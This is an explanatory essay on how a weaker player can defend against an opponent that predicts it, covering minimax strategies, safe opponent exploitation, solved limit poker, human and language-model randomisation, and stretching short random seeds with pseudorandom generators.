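# How a weaker reasoner can defend itself against an opponent that predicts it

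## What does it mean to face an opponent who can predict you?

Sometimes one side in a deal can predict the other's behaviour far better than the other can predict theirs. Suppose a buyer is haggling over a used car, and the seller has software that estimates the most she would pay. Her limit is $10,000, and the seller could get $6,000 for the car elsewhere. A seller who knows her limit can ask $9,900, refuse to move, and expect her to accept, since a gain of $100 is still better for her than no car. She cannot do the same to the seller because she does not know that the seller would settle for $6,000.

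The *predictor* is the side that can forecast the other's choices, whether by reasoning, from data or by running a simulation. The *weaker player* is the side that models its opponent less well than its opponent models it, and may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Its possible defences are to play safe, randomise, commit in advance, refuse to deal, hide information or bring its own AI adviser. Which defences work depends on what the predictor knows and how far the two sides' interests conflict. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has precise terms for both.

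### The basic terms

A *game* consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Rock-paper-scissors has two players and three actions. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, it is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The car sale is a *general-sum game*. Any price between $6,000 and $10,000 leaves both sides better off than no sale, so both want a deal but disagree about the price.

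A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses at random with fixed probabilities, such as rock half the time and paper half the time. A *best response* is the action with the highest average score given what the other player does. Against this mixture, the best response is paper, which beats rock and draws with paper, averaging 0.5 points a round if a win scores 1 and a draw scores 0.

The *security level*, or maximin value, is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and a strategy that guarantees it is a *maximin strategy*. In rock-paper-scissors, any single throw guarantees only −1. Choosing each throw with probability one third guarantees an average of 0, and no strategy guarantees more, so the security level is 0. The car buyer's security level is also 0, because she can always walk away.

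A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors both players mix equally. A less comfortable example comes from Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. Alice decides whether to lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will handle the money. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, go to Alice first and Bob second:

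| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bob, he gets 100 by defecting and 20 by cooperating. Alice can work this out, so in equilibrium she walks out and both get nothing.

The result changes if Bob fixes the robot's strategy first and Alice sees it before she decides. Bob is then the *Stackelberg leader*, the player whose strategy the other observes and best-responds to. If the robot cooperates with probability *p*, trusting gives Alice 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is at least zero when *p* is at least five sixths. Bob therefore sets *p* at five sixths and earns about 33 on average, if Alice trusts him when she is indifferent. This is his *Stackelberg value*, the most he can obtain as leader. Alice gets zero on average, the same as if she had walked out.

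### Predicting the odds and predicting the throw

Alice saw the probability of each action the robot might take, but not which one it would take on the day. This is called *strategy prediction*. *Action prediction* means knowing the exact action, including the outcome of any randomising.

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference between strategy prediction and action prediction with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by drawing each throw from a random number generator. An opponent with strategy prediction learns that the robot throws each move one time in three, which doesn't help because every reply earns an average of 0. An opponent with action prediction learns the next throw and wins every round. The timing of the draw also matters. If Bob picks at random among three robots, one that always throws rock, one that always throws paper and one that always throws scissors, anyone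 who can inspect the chosen robot knows its throw, because the random choice has already been made.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) defines a measure of this difference for any game. The value of information from a simulation is the predictor's average payoff when it sees each action before replying, minus the best average payoff it could get knowing only the probabilities. Against the evenly mixing robot, this is 1 − 0 = 1 per round, the largest value possible in this game. Against a player who always throws rock, it is zero, because the probabilities already reveal the action.

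In the lending game, Bob does worse if Alice can predict the robot's actual move and not just its strategy. She then lends only when the robot is about to cooperate, so the five-sixths robot earns Bob about 17 instead of 33. His best choice becomes a robot that always cooperates, which earns them 20 each. Most of what is known about defending against a predictor depends on this distinction, because randomising protects against strategy prediction but not action prediction.

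Most real predictors fall in between. Suppose one guesses its opponent's next throw correctly with probability *q*, plays the throw that beats its guess, and spreads its errors evenly over the other two throws. It wins with probability *q*, and half of its errors lead to a loss and half to a draw, so it averages *q* − (1 − *q*)/2 points per round. That is zero if it guesses correctly one time in three, and a quarter of a point if it guesses correctly half the time.

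### Three baselines for exploitation

People say that a predictor exploits someone when it gains by predicting them. That leaves open what the gain is measured against, and there are at least three possibilities: the weaker player may fall below her security level, do worse than she would have against an opponent who could not predict her, or receive only a small share of the gain the two sides produce together.

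Rock-paper-scissors shows the first kind. Someone who always throws rock loses every round to a predictor, although she could have guaranteed an average of 0. In zero-sum games the second baseline adds little, because by the minimax theorem two rational players without foresight get their security levels anyway. The third doesn't apply, because there is no joint gain to measure.

All three differ in the car sale. A seller without software knows only that buyers' limits are spread evenly between $6,000 and $12,000. The best fixed price is $9,000, which half of all buyers accept, and the seller makes a profit of $3,000 on each sale. A seller with accurate software instead asks each buyer for $100 less than her limit. The table compares two buyers.

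| | Limit of $10,000 | Limit of $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Security level | $0 | $0 |
| Gain from a seller who cannot predict | $1,000 | $0 (no sale) |
| Gain from a seller who predicts | $100 | $100 |
| Share of the joint gain under prediction | 2.5% of $4,000 | 5% of $2,000 |

Neither buyer ever falls below her security level, so both are safe by the first baseline, and guaranteeing that level would not help them. By the second, prediction costs one buyer $900 but leaves the other $100 better off, because she can now buy a car she could not afford at the fixed price. By the third, both do badly.

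The baselines also correspond to different complaints. The first is a minimum that the player can guarantee through her own choices. The second isolates the effect of prediction, which can help or hurt her. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues proved that the option to simulate benefits only the simulator in zero-sum games, while in some other games it benefits only the simulated player or harms both. The third needs a standard of fair division, such as an equal split, which the payoffs alone do not supply. It is probably closest to what most people mean when they accuse a seller of exploiting them.

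### How well AI predicts individual people

The seller's software in the example predicted perfectly. Real systems fall some way short of that, and how far depends a lot on what they have to predict.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. For each choice, Centaur estimated probabilities based on what the same person had done earlier in the session. Its score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, and specialised models from cognitive psychology scored 0.56. These scores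 mean that Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% (a geometric average), compared with about 57% for the older models, which is an improvement but still far from certainty. The training data concentrated on learning and individual decision-making, and the researchers named economic games and differences between individuals as gaps still to fill.

Other studies simulate particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 receives a person's interview and survey answers and imitates that person on questions it has not seen. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and life circumstances, it matched 72.8% of answers.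 Always picking the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. The participants themselves, asked again two weeks later, matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers, so the simulation came fairly close to the practical ceiling. (An earlier figure of 85% for interview-based simulations of these people is easy to misread. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, it is a percentage of the participants' own consistency and not a raw rate of agreement.)

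The same participants also played five economic games for real money, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, but here the two-hour interviews did not help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fully informed simulation was off by 0.29 on average, while guessing the sample average for everybody was off by 0.28. When the participants played again, their own choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated people stayed too close to the choice that maximises earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people profess but not how those values hold up under material incentives.

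Other studies found similar results. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulations with rich data on each individual reached an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations with only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested language models on nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores to the prompt made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that participant's responses. Dedicated training works better than prompting. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that their model, Chiron, averaged an accuracy of 0.504 over 29 domains, compared with 0.393 to 0.418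 for leading general-purpose models. However, those domains consist mostly of questionnaires and personal writing, so the result is better evidence of how well a model can predict what people say about themselves than of how well it can predict how they bargain.

The evidence closest to the car sale comes from *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), in which language models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated games. In the price negotiations, buyer and seller each had a private valuation, and a player could accept an offer, reject it or leave for another partner. The study compared raw language models with versions of the same models that developers had trained further to be helpful and agreeable. The raw models predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons, but the further-trained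 versions did better in one-shot games and in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history. Training a model to approve of fair and sensible conduct seems to make it worse at predicting grudges and retaliation. A purpose-built predictor may therefore do better in a long negotiation than an off-the-shelf chatbot's performance would suggest. The study ranks the models by how closely their predictions correlate with human decisions, so its results don't show how often a model guesses correctly or how much money its predictions would be worth.

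None of these experiments pitted a person against the model predicting her. The models worked from records of people who had no reason to disguise their habits. Someone who knows she is being predicted may behave differently, and then the accuracy figures would be too high. But the figures could just as well be too low for a firm that has years of a customer's purchases, can train on them directly, and needs to forecast only one number.

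The predictor also does not need to be very accurate. Suppose the seller's software estimates each buyer's limit to within $500, and the seller asks $500 less than the estimate. The buyer with a limit of $10,000 then faces a price between $9,000 and $10,000. She has no reason to refuse it, and she never pays less than the $9,000 that a seller without the software would have asked.

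## What can the weaker player guarantee when interests are directly opposed?

The car buyer could guarantee herself zero by walking away, but that didn't get her a better price. In a zero-sum game, a guarantee is much more useful. The weaker player can choose a strategy that limits how much any opponent can take from her on average, and she can calculate that limit in advance. Against a capable opponent, no other strategy would leave her better off.

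### The minimax theorem

This follows from the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), a paper on the mathematics of parlour games. Let *x* be the weaker player's mixed strategy, *y* the predictor's, and *u*(*x*, *y*) her average payoff. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions,

max*ₓ* min*ᵧ* *u*(*x*, *y*) = min*ᵧ* max*ₓ* *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

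If the weaker player fixes her probabilities first, the predictor sees them and picks the reply that hurts her most. If the predictor goes first, she gets to reply. Going second usually helps, since the second player knows more, but von Neumann proved that this advantage disappears once both sides can randomise. Her expected payoff is then *v*, the *value* of the game, in either order.

Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, traces how von Neumann developed the theorem. He began with players who each pick a single action, and asked what the first should do if the second knew the first's choice, although the rules forbid this. With single actions, the payoff the first player can guarantee is often lower than the payoff the second can hold the first to, and then the game has no solution. Von Neumann therefore let each player choose probabilities and draw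 an action from an urn filled to match them, which ensures that a solution always exists.

The guarantee holds even if the weaker player tells her opponent the probabilities. She chose them by assuming the most damaging reply, so knowing them can only help the predictor find a reply she has already allowed for. The guarantee would fail if the predictor learned, before replying, which ball came out of the urn.

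### A worked example

Suppose the weaker player hides an object on the Left or on the Right, and the predictor looks in one of the two places. She loses 3 if the predictor finds the object on the Left, 1 if it finds the object on the Right, and nothing if it looks in the wrong place.

If she hides on the Left with probability *p*, she loses 3*p* on average when the predictor looks Left and 1 − *p* when it looks Right. A predictor that knows *p* looks wherever her average loss is larger. Raising *p* increases the first loss and reduces the second, so her worst case is smallest when the two are equal, at *p* = 1/4, where she loses 0.75 on average.

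| How she hides | Average loss if it looks Left | Average loss if it looks Right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left with probability 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The predictor can also guarantee itself an average of 0.75, wherever she hides, by looking Left a quarter of the time. The value of the game to her is therefore −0.75. If neither player could randomise, the result would depend on who chose first. She would lose 1 if she did and nothing if the predictor did.

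Here a fair coin would double her loss compared with the safe mixture, and it does worse even than always hiding on the Right, which is completely predictable. The right probabilities depend on the stakes. If she loses *a* when found on the Left and *b* when found on the Right, the safe probability of hiding on the Left is *b*/(*a* + *b*), which equals one half only when the stakes are equal. With stakes of 99 and 1, she should hide on the Left one time in a hundred, for an average loss of 0.99. With a fair coin, her average loss could be 49.5. Equal probabilities are safe in rock-paper-scissors because every win is worth the same.

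### Why she needs no model of her opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, the weaker player can play a Nash equilibrium strategy without predicting her opponent, even though a Nash equilibrium consists of best responses. This is because her equilibrium strategies are the same as her maximin strategies.

If both players use safe strategies, she gets exactly *v*, because her strategy guarantees her at least *v* and the predictor's strategy limits her to at most *v*. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. Conversely, both strategies in any equilibrium are safe. Her payoff must be *v*, since a player getting less than their guarantee would switch to a safe strategy. The predictor is already giving the reply that hurts her most, so her strategy earns at least *v* against any reply. The same argument applies to the predictor's strategy.

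As Kjeldsen recounts, von Neumann observed that in a two-player zero-sum game, any optimal strategy for one player, paired with any optimal strategy for the other, produces the same value. The equilibria are *interchangeable*, so the weaker player can choose any optimal strategy without knowing which one her opponent has in mind. She needs to know only the rules and payoffs, not how the predictor thinks. Other games can have equilibria that aren't interchangeable. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are fine if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if each follows a different convention.

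The Alignment Forum post *Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* also gives a good argument that a safe strategy is her best choice against a strong predictor. An opponent that knows her strategy and responds rationally will never let her average more than *v*, because it could always hold her to *v* by playing safe itself. Her own safe strategy never averages less than *v*, so no other strategy can do better against such an opponent. If the opponent is worse than she feared, though, another strategy might have earned her more.

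### The price of playing safe

If the predictor always looks Left, the safe mixture still loses 0.75 a round, while always hiding on the Right would lose nothing. Kjeldsen mentions the common criticism that the minimax solution is too defensive. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that a player can often earn much more by departing from equilibrium.

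The weaker player's model of her opponent may be wrong, and *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response to a mistaken model can be highly exploitable. As a compromise, she can accept a small, known risk by playing an *ε-safe* strategy, whose worst case is at most ε below the value of the game. With ε set at 0.05, she may hide on the Left 20% of the time instead of 25%. She then loses 0.6 a round to the fool and at most 0.8 to anyone else. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a way to find such strategies, called the restricted Nash response. She assumes that her opponent plays as she expects with some fixed probability and otherwise plays a best response to her.

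This still gives up part of the guarantee. Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that a player could not exploit an opponent without giving up some of it, but they disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their method is to risk only what the opponent's errors have already given away. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that the method depends on identifying *gifts*. An opponent's strategy is a gift if the player has at least one equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response.

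The hiding game contains no gifts. When she plays the safe mixture, she loses 0.75 on average whichever guess the predictor makes, so it cannot make a mistake that helps her. Gifts become possible if the game also includes a garden shed where the predictor may look but she never hides anything. Each time it looks there, she loses nothing instead of 0.75, which is a gift of 0.75.

She keeps a running total of these gifts, starting at zero. Before each round, she works out the best response to her model of the opponent and how far its worst-case payoff falls below the game's value. If the total covers that shortfall, she plays the best response; otherwise she plays safe. After the round, she adds to the total her expected payoff against what the opponent actually did, and subtracts the game's value.

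Suppose the predictor looks in the shed once, which leaves her with an account of 0.75, and she then estimates from her model that it rarely looks Right. Always hiding on the Right risks a loss of 1 per round, which is 0.25 worse than the safe loss, so her account covers three rounds of it. If the model is correct, she saves up to 0.75 in each of them. If the predictor was laying a trap and looks Right all three times, her account is empty and she goes back to playing safe. She has then lost 3 over the four rounds, which is four times the safe loss of 0.75, so she is no worse off than the guarantee.

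When the weaker player tallies the winnings she can safely risk, she must leave out those due to luck. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses evenly at random wins a third of her rounds even if her opponent makes no mistakes. If she gambled those winnings, a predictor could take them back, but her unlucky losses would remain, so she would lose on average. When information is hidden, as in poker, she may not know what her opponent would have done with other cards, so the method credits her only with what she would have earned against the most hostile strategy consistent with what she saw.

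The original algorithms for safe exploitation require an exact equilibrium, which players of large games rarely have. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst case of the approximate strategy the player already uses, a lower baseline that she can calculate. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, likewise argue that the traditional standard is too strict for strategies that are already exploitable. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), agents measure the worst case of each candidate strategy in the full game and limit their risk according to their confidence in their model of the opponent.

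Opponent modelling has also had quite limited success so far in games with hidden information, according to *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025). A weaker player has particular reason to be careful with these models, because an opponent that understands her better than she understands it can pretend to have a weakness. The account limits how much she can lose to such a pretence, but it doesn't help her detect one.

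### Poker as a test case

Safe strategies can also be computed for some games much larger than the hiding game, including a form of poker. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, computed a nearly unbeatable strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Their program, Cepheus, chooses its actions with fixed probabilities in each situation and uses no model of its opponent.

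The details are in an extended version of the paper by Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017). The game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after the removal of symmetries. The researchers had two copies of the strategy play each other repeatedly. At each decision point their algorithm tracked how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifted probability towards the actions it had come to regret not taking. After 68.5 days on 200 computers, the strategy could lose at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, averaged over both seats, to an opponent that played perfectly against it. (The big blind is the basic unit of stakes.)

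The researchers described the game as "essentially solved", meaning that a lifetime of play could not distinguish Cepheus's strategy from a perfect one with 95% confidence. They took a lifetime to be 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. An opponent who played that long without a mistake would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but the standard deviation from luck would be about 39,000, so Cepheus would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of being ahead.

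The dealer has an advantage worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so even a perfect player in the other seat should expect to lose that much. The guarantee applies only to the average over both seats, where the gain and loss cancel out because the players take turns as dealer.

Bowling and colleagues also put Cepheus online, where visitors could play against it and inspect its strategy. Over 3.5 million hands, it won an average of 169.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Many of the visitors were probably weak players, but among those who played at least 500 hands, even the best fifth lost 87 thousandths per hand. Professionals typically aim to win 50 thousandths per hand against a weaker opponent. Safe play can evidently be quite profitable in a game where opponents have many chances to make mistakes. But the calculated worst case is better evidence for the guarantee,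 because no human visitor could work out a perfect reply to a strategy of that size.

Playing safely can mean giving up most of the possible winnings. Against each of two older poker programs, Cepheus's safe strategy won less than a tenth of what a perfect opponent could have won. A perfect opponent could have won 440.8 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Hyperborean 2009, but Cepheus won 18.9. Against Polaris 2008, which had narrowly beaten human professionals, a perfect opponent could have won 235.3, but Cepheus won 22.2.

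Computing such a strategy is often the harder problem. The no-limit version of the same game, in which players choose how much to bet, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, according to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019).

### Where the guarantee stops

The minimax theorem concerns average losses, and a single round can be much worse than the average. In the hiding game, the safe mixture has an average loss of 0.75, but against a predictor that always looks Left, the weaker player has a one-in-four chance of losing 3 each round and otherwise loses nothing. Over 100 rounds her average loss will probably fall between about 0.6 and 0.9, but a single loss of 3 could still be disastrous. If she has only 2 left and losing more would ruin her, hiding on the Right for certain is the sensible choice for that round, although its average loss may be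 higher. In *Repeated zero-sum games with budget*, Sørensen studies games that repeat until one side runs out of money, and finds that the best strategy may depend on how much each side has left. The payoffs in the calculation have to reflect how much a loss would hurt her, which may be more than the money lost.

A different problem arises with three or more players, because the others can act together. Suppose three people simultaneously choose heads or tails. If one of them differs from the other two, she pays 1 to each of them, and if all three match, nobody pays. It is an equilibrium for all three to toss fair coins, and each then averages zero. But if the other two both choose heads every time, a player who tosses a fair coin differs from them in half of the rounds and loses an average of 1 per round. Changing her probabilities doesn't help if the others can predict them, since they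 can both choose whichever side she chooses less often. Her security level is therefore −1, although her equilibrium payoff is 0.

The order of play matters again. If the other two had to fix their probabilities first, each tossing a separate coin, she could see the odds and always average at least zero. The two sides of von Neumann's equation are now −1 and 0, so a predictor gains from knowing her strategy. The equilibria are also not interchangeable. The players are in equilibrium if they all choose heads or all choose tails, but if she plays tails while the others play heads, she loses 2.

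She can regain a guarantee by treating everyone else as a single opponent, which makes the game two-sided again. That guarantee is only −1 here, and it may be far too pessimistic if the others don't plan to cooperate with each other. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a program that plays chess, Go and poker, covers only two-player zero-sum games, partly because equilibrium play has less meaningful guarantees in other games.

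Coordinating can also help weaker players who face one predictor. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) distinguishes teams whose members randomise independently from teams that can synchronise their actions. In the heads-or-tails game, two teammates who toss separate coins can guarantee only zero between them, however they weight the coins. If they both follow a single coin toss that the predictor cannot see, the predictor is the odd one out half of the time and they gain 1 a round. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies the same situation in poker, where two players collude against a third, and identifies this kind of coordination before play as the best a team can do.

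## How much randomness does that guarantee need, and where can it come from?

The safe strategies for the hiding game and for poker require the weaker player to choose her actions at random, with the right probabilities and in a way the predictor can't foresee. People are bad at doing this in their heads, and their mistakes are regular enough that quite simple machines can find them.

### How badly people randomise

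The standard test is *matching pennies*, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The only safe strategy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

At Bell Laboratories in the 1950s, Claude Shannon and David Hagelbarger each built a machine that played this game against their colleagues. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes Shannon's memo describing his machine. It distinguished eight situations, based on whether the person had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched sides in between. For each situation, it recorded whether the person then switched or stayed. If they had done the same thing the last two times that situation arose, the machine predicted they would do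 it again. Otherwise, it chose at random.

*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hagelbarger's similar machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds. That is only 53.3%, or a gain of about 0.065 per round, but a machine playing against people who chose at random would do this well by luck less than once in a billion attempts. Tian and colleagues wrote a newer program that beat 27 of 30 volunteers. It models people as reasoning a few steps deep. A player may expect the opponent to repeat the last move and respond to that, or may go one step further and respond to that response. The program estimates how each person changes depth after a win or a loss.

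These machines were exploitable too. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, simulated both and added a program that looked for longer repeated patterns. The new program beat Shannon's machine by an average of about 114 to 86 over 200 rounds. Shannon's machine became predictable whenever it stopped playing at random to exploit a pattern.

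Professional tennis players do better, at least on one measure. If both players in a match mix correctly, the server should win equally often with serves to the left and to the right. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) tested this on nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates fitted the theory very closely, while women's fitted less well, though the theory held up when the receiver was a higher-ranked woman.

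However, successive serves should also be independent of each other, and neither the men's nor the women's were. *Nash at Wimbledon*, an earlier paper on the same serves, found that players change direction too often, which is a common human error. This second result matters more to a predictor. As Gauriot and colleagues point out, the receiver's play makes the server's win rates equal, so equal win rates don't show that the serves were hard to predict.

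The evidence from football is weaker. According to Gauriot and colleagues, Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks and found that only 2 of 22 kickers had significantly different scoring rates to the left and right. But most kickers take few penalties and rarely face the same goalkeeper twice, so a modest bias would be hard to detect. Palacios-Huerta and a co-author later reported that footballers also mixed correctly in abstract laboratory games. Another team could not replicate this, and Wooders argued that even the original data did not support it.

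Averages over a whole match can also hide a predictable pattern. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) separated ordinary points from those that could decide a game, for ten of the best male servers of 2010–2015. With the points separated, the players' win rates differed between serve directions, and they used their best serves more often on the big points. In the paper's example, the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe served from one side of the court to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time overall, but only 20% of the time when he was a point from losing the game. In the tie-break he served to the backhand almost every time, and Borg began moving there before the serve. The paper acknowledges that saving a good serve for important points may be sensible if opponents learn to return it, but a predictor can still exploit the pattern.

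### What a shortage of randomness costs

Suppose the weaker player has a fair coin but can't toss it in every round. Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, showed that if she has only (1 − γ)*n* tosses for *n* rounds, a predictor with unlimited computing power can win at least γ per round on average. With 80 tosses for 100 rounds at stakes of 1, γ is 0.2, and she should expect to lose at least 20 to such a predictor. Her security level is 0, so the whole loss counts as exploitation under the first of the three baselines.

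In the proof, the predictor knows how she turns tosses into moves, but not how the tosses fell. Eighty tosses can fall in 2⁸⁰ ways, so the predictor starts with a list of 2⁸⁰ possible plans, one of which she is following. In each round, it bets on the move that most of the remaining plans call for, then crosses off the plans that her actual move rules out.

Every round therefore either earns the predictor money or shortens its list. If the plans split evenly, it only breaks even on average, but it eliminates half of them and so learns one of her 80 bits. If all the plans agree, it learns nothing but wins 1 for certain. In between, suppose that a share *p* of the plans agree with the majority. The predictor's expected gain is 2*p* − 1, and the number of bits it expects to learn is

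*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

These two quantities always add up to at least 1. At *p* = 0.75, for example, the predictor gains 0.5 and learns about 0.81 bits. Over 100 rounds, its winnings and the bits it learns therefore total at least 100 on average. It can learn no more than 80 bits, so it must win at least 20 on average.

A smaller case shows why reusing the tosses doesn't help. With two tosses for three rounds, she might play the first toss, then the second, and then heads if the two matched and tails if they didn't. The predictor can't foresee either of the first two moves, but after seeing them it knows the third and wins 1.

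She can keep her loss to exactly 20 by tossing the coin in the first 80 rounds and playing heads in the last 20. She loses much more if she spreads the same amount of randomness evenly over all 100 rounds. A biased coin that lands heads about 76% of the time produces 0.8 bits per toss by the formula above, so 100 tosses of it produce as much randomness as 80 tosses of a fair coin. But if she uses the biased coin, a predictor that always bets on heads wins about 51 instead of 20.

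Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the result to all two-player zero-sum games. If every safe strategy for one round uses at least β bits, safe play for *n* rounds takes at least β*n* bits. If she falls short by a fixed proportion, an unbounded predictor can beat the value of the game by a fixed amount per round, which depends on the game. The hiding game needs about 0.81 bits per round, since its safe mixture is one quarter to three quarters, and rock-paper-scissors needs about 1.58. A hundred rounds therefore take about 81 bits in the first and 158 in the second. (Games in which the players' interests partly coincide can need far less, as Hubáček and colleagues also show.)

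### Stretching a short seed

The predictor in this proof needs an enormous amount of computation. Reading through 2⁸⁰ plans once, at a billion plans per second, would take about 38 million years. Budinich and Fortnow add that finding the majority is computationally hard in general, so a shortcut is unlikely. If the weaker player turns her few random bits into moves in a complicated enough way, a predictor with limited time may be unable to exploit the shortage of randomness.

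Whether a complicated enough way exists depends on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since it is quick to do, but recovering the primes from the product seems to become very slow as the numbers grow.

Budinich and Fortnow describe a way to stretch a short random *seed* into a long sequence of moves, using a one-way function *f* that never gives the same output for two different inputs:

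1. She tosses a coin to produce two secret strings of bits, *x* and *y*.
2. She applies *f* to *x*, then applies *f* to the result, and continues until she has one result for each round.
3. From each result she takes a single bit. She looks only at the positions where *y* has a 1, and checks whether the result has an odd or even number of 1s there.
4. She plays these bits in reverse order, starting with the last.

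The reverse order matters because the predictor would have to run *f* backwards to get from her earlier moves to the next one.

Cryptographers call such a method a *pseudorandom generator*. By definition, no efficient test can distinguish its output from real coin tosses. It follows that no efficient predictor can win much against it. Nobody can win on average against real coin tosses, so if an efficient predictor won noticeably against the generator, we could use its winnings as a test to tell the two apart.

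Budinich and Fortnow prove that if one-way functions exist, *n*^δ coin tosses are enough for a game of *n* rounds, for any δ above zero, provided the game is long enough. The average loss per round is then negligible. With δ at one half, a thousand tosses could cover a million rounds. They also prove that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient predictor can find a pattern in any sequence produced this way.

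Hubáček and colleagues extended the converse to other zero-sum games. Their predictor plays a safe strategy until a learning algorithm has worked out the seed from the weaker player's moves, then plays its best response. The proof guarantees the predictor a gain in only one round, and they left open whether an efficient predictor could win a fixed amount per round. They call the existence of one-way functions the major open problem of cryptography, but much of modern encryption already relies on it.

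This is a very good defence for a weaker player because the predictor can know her program and remember every move she has made, as long as the seed stays secret. The seed does need to come from real coin tosses. If she uses her birthday, the predictor has only a short list of dates to try. The seed has to stay secret only until the game ends, because the predictor can't bet on moves she has already made. An encrypted message may need longer protection, since someone could store it today and read it after breaking the cipher in ten years.

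She can manage with even fewer tosses, in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, if she can compute for longer than the predictor, but a weaker player will seldom have that advantage. Budinich and Fortnow prove this result under a stronger assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

### Dice, chips and burnt bones

For a short game, a coin or a die can supply all the randomness she needs. To hide on the Left one time in four, she can toss a coin twice and go Left only if both tosses are heads. The coin has to be fair, and the predictor must not see the result before it chooses where to look.

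Hardware random number generators are faster. They measure physical noise, such as small voltage fluctuations in a circuit. Their output must stay secret too, and the user must trust the manufacturer, who could build a device that outputs a sequence the manufacturer already knows. Ordinary software generators are riskier still. The Mersenne Twister, which the programming language Python uses by default, is fine for simulations, but anyone who sees 624 of its full outputs in a row can calculate the rest.

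Language models are a poor source of randomness. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with 49% probability and "0" otherwise, and got "0" nearly every time. Foster (2026) found much the same in six newer models in *Do Language Models Mix?*. When these models could see their earlier choices, they made the human mistake of balancing outcomes too evenly, but to a greater degree. Asked for ten choices with equal odds, Gemma 4 gave exactly five of each in all 48 runs, whereas ten flips of a fair coin split evenly about a quarter of the time.

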